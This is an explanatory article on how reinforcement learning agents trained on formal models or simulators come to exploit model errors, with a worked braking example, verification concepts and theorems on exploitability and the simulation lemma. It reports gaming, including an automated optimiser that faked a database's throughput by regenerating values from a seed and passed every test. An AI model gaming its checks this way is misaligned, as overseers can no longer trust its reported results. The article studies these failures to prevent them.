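# Reward exploitation in agents trained on formal models of real systems

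## What does a proof about a formal model say about the real system?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Errors on a real car or a live server are expensive, so engineers often let the agent practise on a model of the system instead. Some of these models are formal models, which are mathematical descriptions precise enough for people to prove statements about them, such as that the agent never causes a collision. The proof holds for the model, but the real system can behave differently. Training may then have favoured behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. Conformance testing, which checks whether a model and a real system behave alike, is one way to limit the damage. How much it helps depends on what a proof about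 a model establishes and what it assumes.

### Learning from reward

At any moment the system is in some state. For a car, that might be its position and speed and those of nearby cars. The agent picks an action, such as braking. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, and it learns by changing the policy to earn more reward. The transition model gives the probability of each next state after an action.

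Mathematicians call this kind of model a Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists its five parts: the set of states, the set of actions, the transition model P(s′ | s, a), the reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The designer defines success, and the agent learns how to achieve it during training, so a very simple reward can produce a complicated strategy that nobody planned.

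The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. In an example with γ = 0.99 from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it needs 17. One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. The agent then expects to last about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the effective horizon. If each step takes a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds, and a crash ten seconds away carries about 0.6% of its full weight.

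Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as an average over trajectories:

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The policy and the transition model together generate those trajectories, so changing the transition model may change which policy is best, even if the reward stays the same.

### Why agents practise on models

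Learning by trial and error takes many trials. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles to running them on hardware: robots are expensive, people must attend them, and the work is hard to automate or repeat exactly. A simulator, a program that executes a model, removes most of these obstacles. Modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and a robot that falls over in simulation damages nothing. An agent must encounter rare emergencies to learn to handle them, and a simulator can stage and replay rare or dangerous states on demand, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes in comparing simulated with real data. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar obstacle for software, where large outages and security breaches are too costly or risky to try out for real.

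Policies trained in simulation often work on real machines. Some have beaten human champions at drone racing, and walking robots now routinely run on such policies without further training on the real machine. Manipulating objects is harder because contact, deformation and vision all differ between the simulator and the world.

No simulator is perfect. Most treat a robot's limbs as rigid when real ones bend, and few model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, reducing the motors' torque. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by "abusing modeling inaccuracies". They are writing about hand-built physics simulators, which usually come with no proofs.

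### What a verifier does

A formal model is written in a language in which every expression has one exact meaning. So is the specification, which states the property that behaviour must satisfy, such as "the car always stops before the line". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the property holds. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the model that violates the property.

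A model checker verifies a property by searching the states that the model can reach. A theorem prover builds a chain of logical steps, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks each one. If either tool confirms the property, it holds in every run that the model allows, including runs that no tester would have thought to try.

To cover many possible behaviours, a formal model often leaves outcomes open without giving them probabilities, which logicians call nondeterminism. For example, another driver may brake or accelerate by any amount within some range, and the proof has to hold for the whole range. This works well for hardware protocols and device drivers, because engineers can tolerate an environment model that includes more behaviour than can really occur. Seshia and colleagues doubt that the method carries over to a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible to name all the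 variables that matter, and a model loose enough to be safe would produce too many false alarms. The modeller therefore has to narrow the range, and each narrowing is an assumption about the world that the verifier doesn't check. RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness* teaches students of model checking in their first lecture that a verification is "only as good as the model of the system".

### A small proof, line by line

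*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) opens with a deliberately simplified example that illustrates how such proofs are structured. A car moves along a line, and its position p must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds.

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | `T > 0 and p > 0` | The reaction time is positive and the car starts at a positive position |
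| Control rule | `v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0)` | Choose any velocity for which p + T·v is above zero |
| Physical dynamics | `t := 0; p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T` | The position changes at rate v, for at most T seconds, until the controller runs again |
| Conclusion | `p > 0` | The position is positive after any number of rounds |

The theorem is that if the assumptions hold at the start, p stays above zero however often the control rule and the dynamics alternate. The proof is by induction. In a round that begins with p > 0, the car is at p + s·v after s seconds, where s is at most T. If v is zero or positive, the car has not moved towards the line. If v is negative, the car's position is lowest at the end of the round, at p + T·v, and the control rule permits only velocities that keep this number above zero. The next round therefore also begins with p > 0, so the same argument applies to every round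 of a trip of any length.

Three of the four rows are fairly harmless. Someone can measure the starting position before the car sets off, engineers can program the control rule into the car, and the proof establishes the conclusion. The "physical dynamics" row is different because it contains an assumption about how the world behaves for as long as the car drives, which is that the car takes on the chosen velocity instantly and exactly and the controller never runs late.

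For example, suppose the car is at p = 10 metres and T is one second. The rule permits v = −9 metres per second, since the car would then end at one metre. If the controller next runs after 1.2 seconds instead of one, the car ends at −0.8 metres. If the controller runs on time but the car moves at 10.5 metres per second when the command was 9, it ends at −0.5 metres. The theorem is still true in both cases, because it concerns a model in which neither event can happen.

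The full model, of two cars in one motorway lane, allows much more variation. Reaction time and braking force may vary within bounds, and the car in front may brake as hard as it physically can at any moment. As before, the model's claims about the world are in its assumptions: the lane is straight, no car reverses or exceeds the speed limit, and the controlled car can always brake with at least a stated force. With wider bounds, the theorem applies to more real cars, but finding out whether a particular car on a wet road stays within them requires measurement.

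### Three things that "verified" can mean

When engineers call a system like this verified, they may have proved any of three quite different things.

A proof may establish a property of the model, as in the toy example. The control rule there describes a family of acceptable controllers, and the proof covers all of them, even if none of them exists yet as a running program.

A proof may show that a program matches the model. In *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) automatically translate models written in a formal language, which combines differential equations with communicating programs, into C. A computer cannot follow a differential equation continuously, so the generated code advances in small time steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the model meets certain robustness conditions, each step of the code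 can be matched by a step of the model and vice versa, with times that differ by less than a tolerance h and values that differ by no more than a tolerance ε. For the differential equations, a smaller time step gives closer agreement. Since the program contains the discretised physics as well as the controller, running it amounts to simulating the model with a known bound on the error.

Agents commonly train in simulators that have no such proof, and these can differ greatly from the formal model. The motorway exercise came with a written specification and a ready-made simulator. In the specification, braking slows a moving car. In the simulator, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 responded to the brake by speeding up to 15. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct braking, trained new controllers, and later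 found 181 simulated crashes in one traffic setting and 40 in another that happened even though the car made an emergency stop. Their proof had ruled those crashes out. The simulator's coarse time step caused them, and they disappeared with finer steps. Some verification tools, by design, assume no formal relation between the training environment and the formal model. One example is *COOL-MC* (2022), which trains policies and checks them with a model checker.

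Lastly, engineers may have proved that a particular trained controller is safe within the model. In the toy example, the controller could be a neural network that reads the position p and outputs a velocity v. The verifier then has to show that the network's output satisfies p + T·v > 0 for every p > 0. Together with the theorem about the model, this proves that the controller is safe within it.

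Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, did this for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. They reduced safety to a condition on single doses: the current concentration plus the highest rise that the next dose can cause must not exceed the toxic limit. One tool checked the network against this condition. A proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs for a machine to check, then established that a network which meets the condition never exceeds the limit, however many doses it gives, provided the doses are far enough apart. (The network learned by copying a rule-based dosing scheme. The authors name a controller trained by reinforcement learning as a more relevant use of the method.)

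The proof applies to a model that treats the body as one uniform volume, from which the drug drains at a rate proportional to its concentration. Sirman and colleagues say that more accurate models of vancomycin exist and that they chose the simple one to keep the proof tractable. The simulation that produced the training data adjusts the volume for age and weight, but the verified condition uses an unadjusted volume, because the adjustment would have made the condition nonlinear, which the tools could not handle. A real patient whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly than the assumed rate would reach a higher peak than the theorem allows for.

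Researchers could in principle have all three kinds of proof and still not know whether their model is right. The proofs connect a model to a property, a program to a model, and a network to a model, all of which are mathematical objects. The program counts as one because the proof uses a formal definition of its programming language. The road and the patient are not mathematical objects, so only observation can connect a model to them.

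### The requirement, model and evaluation gaps

Krentsel and colleagues name what can go wrong with software that AI agents produce, and their scheme applies equally well to a trained policy. An evaluator, such as a test suite or a proof, accepts or rejects an implementation by checking it against written requirements under a model of the environment. The requirements stand in for what people want, and the model stands in for the world.

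The requirement gap is the difference between the written requirements, or the reward, and what people want. In the toy example the only requirement is that p stays positive, and a car that never moves satisfies it. The model gap is any difference between the model and the real system that affects whether behaviour is acceptable. The controller that runs 0.2 seconds late is one example. Krentsel and colleagues mention another from data storage, where a proof that data survive a crash may rely on a guarantee about writing to disk that the device does not provide. The evaluation gap occurs when the evaluator accepts something that breaks the written requirements on a run that the model allows. For example, a tester might try the toy controller from a thousand starting positions, miss the one where it fails, and accept the controller.

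One failure can involve more than one of these gaps. Krentsel and colleagues describe an automated optimiser that was meant to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It reported roughly six times the throughput, and the result passed every correctness test. The benchmark used predictable values, so instead of storing the data, the new version kept a seed and regenerated the values on request. There was a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its clients put in, and a model gap, because real clients do not send predictable values. Less predictable test data would have narrowed the model gap but left the requirement incomplete.

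The evaluation gap consists of runs that the model allows but that violate the requirements. A sound proof closes the gap by showing that there are no such runs. This depends on the tools being correct. In the vancomycin project, the proof assistant takes the network checker's result as an axiom, without a certificate it could check, so a bug in the checker could invalidate the proof.

The proof does not narrow the other two gaps, because it takes the requirements and the model as premises. Proof assistants have the same limit in pure mathematics. The kernel can check every step of a proof, but *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) concedes that in general only human experts can judge whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Expert reading is not enough for the model gap, because someone must also compare the model with the system it describes. Krentsel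 and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, no such comparison can generally certify that the gap is closed. An agent in training tries many policies and keeps the ones that score best, including any that score well because of the gap.

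## How does training find the places where the model is wrong?

Training compares policies by the reward they earn in the model and keeps those that earn the most. It does not search for errors in the model, but if an error raises the reward of some policies, training tends to keep them for the same reason it keeps good ones. A car that must stop before a line is an example simple enough to work out by hand.

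### A car that brakes too late

The car approaches the line at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The agent earns more reward the sooner the car comes to rest at the line, and receives a large penalty if the car crosses it. In this simplified example, a policy is a single number d, the distance from the line at which the car starts to brake. The car then brakes evenly, just hard enough to stop at the line.

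A car at speed v that slows at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Published verified models use the same physics. The cruise-control model in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) includes this term in its condition for a safe gap between two cars. The model in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) allows a car to accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards.

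Suppose the model sets b to 6 m/s², and engineers have proved that the car never crosses the line if it starts braking at least its stopping distance away. That distance is 400/12, or 33.3 metres, so the proof covers every policy with d of at least 33.3 metres. Braking later saves time because the car covers more of the road at full speed, so the best policy in the model starts braking exactly 33.3 metres before the line.

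Now suppose the road is wet, so the car can brake at no more than 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop. After 33.3 metres of braking its speed is √(400 − 2 × 4 × 33.3), so it crosses the line at about 11.5 m/s.

| Braking starts | Time from the 60-metre mark to rest, in the model | Result on the wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m before the line | 6.0 s | Stops at the line |
| 50 m | 5.5 s | Stops at the line |
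| 40 m | 5.0 s | Crosses at 8.9 m/s |
| 33.3 m | 4.7 s | Crosses at 11.5 m/s |

The policy that brakes from 60 metres is safe on both roads. It ranks last of the four in the model because the extra caution adds 1.3 seconds and prevents nothing there. Longer training makes the problem worse, since a better optimiser gets closer to 33.3 metres.

The figures of 6 and 4 were chosen for easy arithmetic, and real cars brake harder. Ahrens, Arnold and colleagues (2026) braked two modern cars as hard as they could in *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface*. The cars averaged 0.902g and 0.962g on dry asphalt and 0.787g and 0.818g on wet, so water reduced their braking by 13% and 15%. A shortfall of that size is still dangerous for a policy with no margin. The fraction of its initial speed that the car has left at the line equals the square root of the fractional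 shortfall in braking. With a 13% shortfall, the car crosses at about 7 m/s, and even a 1% shortfall leaves it moving at 2 m/s.

An agent can choose 33.3 metres without knowing about wet roads or wanting to deceive anyone. A ten-line program that tried every braking distance from 20 to 80 metres and kept the one with the highest modelled reward would choose it too. Krentsel and colleagues make the same point about coding agents that game a benchmark.

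### Why the winner is usually overrated

For any policy π, one can write

J_model(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where J is the expected total reward and e(π) is the model's error for that policy. Training maximises the sum. A policy can come out on top because it is good or because e(π) is large, and no comparison inside the model can tell which.

Picking the option with the highest estimate tends to favor overestimated options, even when the errors are random. Smith and Winkler give an example, reproduced in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, with three options that are all worth zero. Someone estimates each one with a random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then picks the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.85 too high. With ten options it would be about 1.5 too high, and with a thousand about 3.2. Training compares far more than a thousand policies,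 but many of them are near copies with similar errors, which weakens the effect.

Economists see the same effect in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of what was being sold. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. It also cites experiments in which groups of three or four bidders made some profit and groups of six or seven lost money.

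For robot simulators, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof. Suppose engineers draw n versions of a simulator at random, with different masses and friction, and train on the average of the n scores. The winning policy scores at least as high on that draw as the truly best policy does, since otherwise it would not have won. If one repeats the whole exercise many times and averages, the winner's score must be at least the true optimum:

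E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] ≥ max over θ of E[ J(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and Ĵₙ for the average score over the n simulators. Muratore and colleagues call the difference the simulation optimisation bias. It never increases as n grows.

An error in a formal model is usually more harmful because it is fixed. The model's braking strength of 6 does not average out over many runs. In the example, e(π) is zero for every policy that brakes from 50 metres or more. It is large for policies that start braking between 50 and 33.3 metres before the line, which stop in time in the model but cross the line on the wet road. The best policy in the model is one of these, so training selects directly on the error. Running more episodes in the same model only makes the agent more likely to find the late-braking policies.

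It is also not enough for a model to be accurate on average. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built an artificial version of the real task of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed it so that no assignment could beat a random one. When they applied a standard method, which uses a statistical model to choose assignments and also uses a model to evaluate them, the estimated gain was around 60%. Published estimates of the gains in the real task, made with similar methods, range from 22% to 75%.

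Bastani and colleagues also constructed cases in which the false gains remained even though the model was accurate on fresh data and the analysts used separate data for choosing and evaluating policies. A model's bias can be small on the old data and large on the cases that a new policy brings about. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) describes the equivalent in reinforcement learning, where a model may be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Both papers are about models learned from data, but the formula with e(π) applies however the model was made.

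### Four routes into the gap

The braking car ends up at the limit of what the proof allows. This is common, because a safety condition usually forbids something that would be faster or cheaper, so the highest reward lies right beside the forbidden region. Having no margin is harmless in the model, but on the real system any error in the unfavourable direction takes the policy into that region.

Hardware tests without any formal proof have had the same result. In *SPiDR* (2025), policies trained across many randomly varied simulators met a safety constraint in simulation but badly violated it on real machines, including a remote-control car that often overshot its target.

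Engineers can widen the margin by proving safety for the worst case, but the margin can then be too wide to be practical. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated the safe distance between two cars both travelling at 25 m/s. It ranges from 1.4 metres, when the car behind has much better braking, to 727 metres, when the car behind is on ice and the one in front is not. Because nobody would accept a car that always kept 727 metres back, designers assume milder conditions, and training produces a policy that drives at the limit those assumptions allow.

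A policy can also gain from an effect that the model leaves out. The effect never lowers the policy's reward in the model, however much the policy relies on its absence. Suppose the real brakes respond half a second late, a delay that the model omits. The car travels 10 metres before it begins to slow, has 23.3 metres left, and crosses the line at about 11 m/s even on a dry road.

Koopman and colleagues list many such effects, including worn tyres, water on the brakes, and bends, where the grip used to turn the car is not available to stop it. They also mention brakes that fade as they overheat, which a policy can cause by how it drives. If it accelerates hard between lines and brakes hard at each one, its tenth stop may take longer than its first, while in a model without heat all ten are identical. A robot's policy can similarly use full torque at every step in a simulator that does not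 model the battery. Such omissions are sometimes easy to fix once someone has found them. *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) describes earlier work in which researchers measured a four-legged robot's motor behaviour and sensor delay and added them to the simulator, after which the trained policy worked on the real robot.

A third opportunity for exploitation exists even where the formal model is right. In the notation of the toy proof, a careful modeller could write `b := *; ?(4 ≤ b and b ≤ 6)`, which allows any braking strength from 4 to 6, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. A simulator needs a specific value, so its programmer has to choose one or a rule for drawing one. If the programmer chooses 6, the agent never experiences weaker braking and learns to brake at 33.3 metres, although the proof covers only policies that brake from 50 metres.

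A shield, which blocks actions not proved safe in the formal model, would catch this mistake. It would not protect the reward, which the proof usually doesn't cover. Suppose other drivers may or may not give way when the car merges, but always do in the simulator. The agent learns to head for every gap at full speed. On a real road, the shield makes it brake hard whenever a driver does not give way, and it may arrive later than a more patient policy would. Something similar can happen with learned simulators. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes a simulated video game that had become stuck in a mode without fireballs, where policies got perfect scores that they could not match in the real game.

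Finally, a policy can move into states where nobody has checked the model. If engineers measured braking only at speeds up to 20 m/s, the formula v²/(2b) still gives a stopping distance at higher speeds, so an agent rewarded for speed may drive at 50 m/s and rely on a computed distance of 208 metres. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, explains that optimisation pushes the policy towards unfamiliar states in which the model wrongly predicts high returns. The reward determines which unfamiliar states the policy moves towards. According to *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018), physics simulators tend to be accurate for static gaits and inaccurate for highly dynamic ones, and a reward for speed favours the dynamic ones.

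Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured how far policies strayed. The simulators were neural networks trained on recordings of a four-legged robot that never fell, and they hardly ever predicted a fall. Policies that failed had wandered 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than a reference policy that walked well. (Singh tested them in a separate physics simulator, without a physical robot.)

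A formal proof gives no warning in such states: a theorem about a straight lane simply stops applying when the car enters a bend.

### Telling exploitation from ordinary transfer failure

Tangri and Calliess (2026) warn in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that a policy that satisfies its safety constraint in simulation can violate it in production. The violation alone does not show whether training favoured the policy because of an error in the simulation. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate the difference with a software race, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. It is an ordinary failure if the program happened to contain a race and the tests missed it. But if an agent removed the locks that prevented the race because the program ran faster without them, and the tests missed it, the error in the test environment helped to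 select the faulty program.

The car can also fail without having exploited the simulator. Suppose glare from the wet road hides the line from the camera. The policy that brakes from 60 metres and the one that brakes from 33.3 metres both cross the line at 20 m/s. The simulator had no glare, but this omission gave neither policy an advantage over the other in training. The distinction between this kind of failure and exploitation is not sharp, because a policy that slowed down whenever detection of the line was uncertain might have coped, and it would have scored lower in a simulator without glare.

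Engineers can save copies of the policy during training and score each one both in the model and on the real system. Suppose successive copies of the car's policy brake from 60, 50, 40 and 33.3 metres. The modelled reward rises throughout, while the real reward rises at first, because braking from 50 metres is faster than from 60 and still safe, and then collapses. Modelled reward that keeps rising while real reward falls is strong evidence of exploitation. In an ordinary transfer failure, the real score is more likely to be poor from the start or to follow the modelled score at a lower level.

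Comparing predicted with actual returns only for the finished policy takes less work but is less informative. *Dream-MPC* (2026) made this comparison on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and found small differences, which suggest that the policy was not exploiting its learned model. A large difference would have been ambiguous, because glare also produces one.

Singh's results come closer to showing predicted return rising as test performance worsens, although they compare simulators rather than stages of training. Policies from three rebuilt simulators had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and all three fell in every test episode. A policy from the original team's simulator had a predicted return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of test episodes.

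Testing every copy on a real road would be reckless, so engineers may have to get the real score from a test track or a more detailed simulator, though the simulator would have its own errors. The real score must also measure the right thing. Singh's first measure ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine even though their policies only stood still.

Another test is to repair the suspected error, retrain the agent, and see whether the behaviour disappears. If engineers set the braking strength to 4, the best policy brakes from 50 metres, so the wrong figure caused the late braking. If they add glare but leave the braking strength at 6, the agent may learn to handle glare, but it will still brake at 33.3 metres whenever it can see the line. Retraining without the repair is also useful, because two training runs can differ by chance.

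Retraining on a better model can fix ordinary failures too, so a successful repair test identifies the error responsible, but the two reward curves are still needed to show that training selected for it. A failed repair also proves little, because replacing a whole learned simulator, unlike changing a 6 to a 4, may remove one error and introduce others. Singh suspected that the recordings were too narrow and trained new simulators on six million steps of much more varied data, but the policies still did not walk. One learned to end each simulated episode at once, because a penalty for uncertain predictions outweighed any reward it could earn by walking. Singh later traced part of the trouble to two mistakes in how the new simulators were built.

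### A wrong model or a badly written reward?

Model exploitation resembles the better-known reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Krentsel and colleagues use the same term for both, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that every case of model exploitation can be restated as a case of reward hacking, though not the reverse. The two are still quite different for someone trying to find and fix the fault.

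Suppose the model has the right braking strength, but the designers reward the car for reaching the line early and forget to penalise it for driving across. The agent never brakes, and anyone watching the simulation can see the car cross the line. If instead the model has the wrong braking strength and the agent exploits the error, the simulated car stops at the line every time, and the problem appears only on a real road or in a better model of one.

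Krentsel and colleagues describe a failure that came purely from a badly written objective and that better knowledge of the world would not have prevented. An optimiser had to balance the load among the "experts", the specialised parts of a neural network, and it improved its score by sending some of them no work.

Safety conditions can be incomplete in the same way. Koopman and colleagues found that a published formula for following distance compared only where the two cars would stop. A car with better brakes than the one in front could satisfy the formula and still hit that car while braking. An agent trained to follow as closely as the formula allows could learn to cause such collisions, and more accurate friction data would not prevent them. The remedy is to require the cars to stay apart at every moment.

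Changing the reward is easier than correcting the model, but it leaves the error in place. A penalty for braking later than 50 metres would keep this car behind this line. The model would still contain a braking strength of 6, and it would go on overrating every other policy that depends on that number, such as one that follows the car in front too closely.

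## Can a more accurate model rule exploitation out?

If the simulated car braked exactly as the real one does, the agent would have no error to exploit. No model is exact, though, so engineers need to know how accurate theirs must be. Recent theory shows that when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, almost any error, even a small one, makes the model rank some worse policy above a better one. It also shows that a more accurate model limits how much worse that policy can be, and that the limit depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

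### Ranking policies in the wrong order

Because training only compares policies, a model that overrates them all by the same amount still leads to the right choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitability by order. Fix a task and a set of policies. The model and reality are exploitable on that set if it contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J_model(π′) > J_model(π) and J_real(π) > J_real(π′)

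The braking car fits the definition, with π braking from 50 metres and π′ from 33.3. One such pair makes a model exploitable, even if training would never find it. Exploitability is therefore a weaker condition than model exploitation, in which training selects the overrated policy.

A model's predictive accuracy does not guarantee that it ranks actions correctly. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a learned model's one-step prediction accuracy did not always correlate with the resulting controller's performance. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can fit the average next observation and still put candidate actions in the wrong order.

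A model can also be wrong and still rank policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has an example with three states and two actions, in which the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in the first state. The wrong model mixes the true transition probabilities with a 30% weight on picking the next state uniformly at random, which shifts some of the probabilities by 14 percentage points. Each policy in the example chooses the first action with a fixed probability θ in every state. Policies with a higher θ rank higher under both the true model and the wrong one, so the two models agree on the order of every pair of these policies.

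### Why a small error is enough

The central theorem is that any two transition models are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset, unless one of the models is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial model gives every policy the same reward, as a simulator that ignored the controls would. Equivalent models rank every pair of policies the same way. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

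The theorem applies to errors of any size. Even a model that is off by one part in a billion is exploitable unless it reproduces the real ranking exactly.

The proof compares the gradient of expected reward in the model with the gradient in reality. The gradient is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises expected reward fastest. Suppose two action probabilities can be changed independently. In the model, a small increase in the first adds 2 to the expected reward, and the same increase in the second adds 1. In reality, the first adds 1 and the second adds 2. Raising the first and lowering the second by that amount then gains 1 in the model and loses 1 in reality, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. Such a change exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions.

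Exploitation is ruled out only if the two models' reward gradients point the same way at every setting. Every small change that raises expected reward in one model then raises it in the other, and the proof shows that the models must rank all policies alike, which makes them equivalent. This is the hard part of the proof, because gradients could in general agree in one region and disagree elsewhere. In a finite system, however, the expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that line up throughout one small region line up everywhere.

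The argument is shorter if agents may toss a coin before they start. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) used it for rewards, and it carries over to models. Suppose the model and reality agree on which policy is best and which is worst, but a third policy's value lies 60% of the way from worst to best in the model and only 40% of the way in reality. An agent that tosses a fair coin, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, earns the halfway value on average in both. This coin-toss policy is therefore worse than the third policy in the model but better in reality. To prevent such reversals, every policy's value would have to lie at the same fraction of the way from worst to best in both, so the model and reality would again have to be equivalent.

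The volume condition excludes finite sets of policies and thin sets, such as the policies that use the same probability θ in all three states. These policies form a line in the three-dimensional space of policies that can use a different probability in each state. If the agent can choose any policy in that larger space, the blended model becomes exploitable, because the value of a change in one state relative to a change in another differs between the blended model and the true one.

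The theorem also holds on the set of policies within any fixed distance of the best, and on the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, because both sets have volume. Reversed pairs are therefore not confined to bad or erratic policies that training would never produce. The theorem does not strictly apply to a neural network with fewer parameters than the system has states, because such a network covers only a thin slice of the possible policies. This gives little protection, since the argument about dials works just as well for the network's parameters, and two parameters are enough if the gradients differ.

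### Exploitation as a kind of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in the same way, except that they compare two reward functions in one environment. In their example, a homeowner values three clean rooms equally. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may ignore the kitchen, but a result the owner likes less never gets a higher reward than one the owner likes more. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone gets a higher reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner prefers the two clean rooms.

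Any case of exploitation can be turned into a hack. Keep the real road and write a new reward that pays for each state and action according to how much more often the late-braking car visits it than the cautious one, and charges for those it visits less often. Among other things, this reward pays the car for driving at full speed 40 metres from the line. It prefers the late-braking policy on the real road, where the original reward prefers the cautious one. (No designer would write such a reward, so the construction says nothing about how to repair the model.)

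Some reward errors have effects that no error in the transition model could produce. Suppose the designer wants the agent to press a left-hand button but by mistake rewards it for pressing the right-hand one. The agent will keep pressing the right-hand button. An error in the transition model could not cause this, because the number of presses does not depend on what happens after each press.

For rewards, a finite list of policies offers a way out. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any intended reward there is a different, non-trivial reward that never reverses the order of two policies on the list. They change the intended reward gradually towards one that would reverse some pair, and stop when the first two policies tie. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof needed but did not state, which rules out some degenerate lists.)

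Nobody has a matching theorem for transition models. Expected reward depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way than on the rewards, and the probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. One counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. Of its three policies, one always matches, one never does, and one plays the same action everywhere. Whatever the transition probabilities, the first earns the maximum, the second earns nothing and the third earns something in between. The order is the same in every model, so no model is safe without being equivalent. No exploitation occurs in this example, but it shows that the guarantee for rewards does not always hold for transition models.

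A finite list of policies does help in another way. If no two policies on it have real values closer than some minimum, a model whose error on each policy's value is less than half that minimum cannot reverse the order of any pair. But a system with 100 states and two actions has about 10³⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state, so some of their values must be equal or almost equal. Reversing two almost equal policies loses almost no real value, however, so the difference in real value between reversed policies matters more than whether a reversal occurs.

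### How one-step errors add up

The simulation lemma turns a model's error in single steps into a bound on its error in total reward, which is needed to bound the size of any exploitation. Kearns and Singh (2002) needed the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that explores an unknown environment and must know how often to try each action before its estimates are good enough to plan with. They proved that if the model's transition probabilities are close enough to the real ones for every state and action, then every policy's expected reward in the model is close to its real expected reward.

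Later versions measure the one-step error by a number δ, called the total variation distance. It is the largest amount by which the model and reality can differ in the probability of any event one step ahead, in the worst state and for the worst action. If δ is 0.01, no such probability is off by more than one percentage point. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1 and write H for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so that no policy can earn more than H in total. The classic form of the lemma is then

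|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ δH(H − 1)

Roughly, H steps matter, the model has a probability δ of diverging from reality at each one, and each divergence can spoil up to H of later reward.

With H = 100 and δ = 0.01, this allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100. With δ = 0.02 it allows 198, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the old proof, which in effect lets a prediction go wrong again after it has already gone wrong. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least (1 − δ)ᵗ of it is left after t steps, so with δ = 0.01 at least 37% remains after 100 steps. Adding up the steps gives

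|J_model(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

which is about 50 in the first case and 66 in the second.

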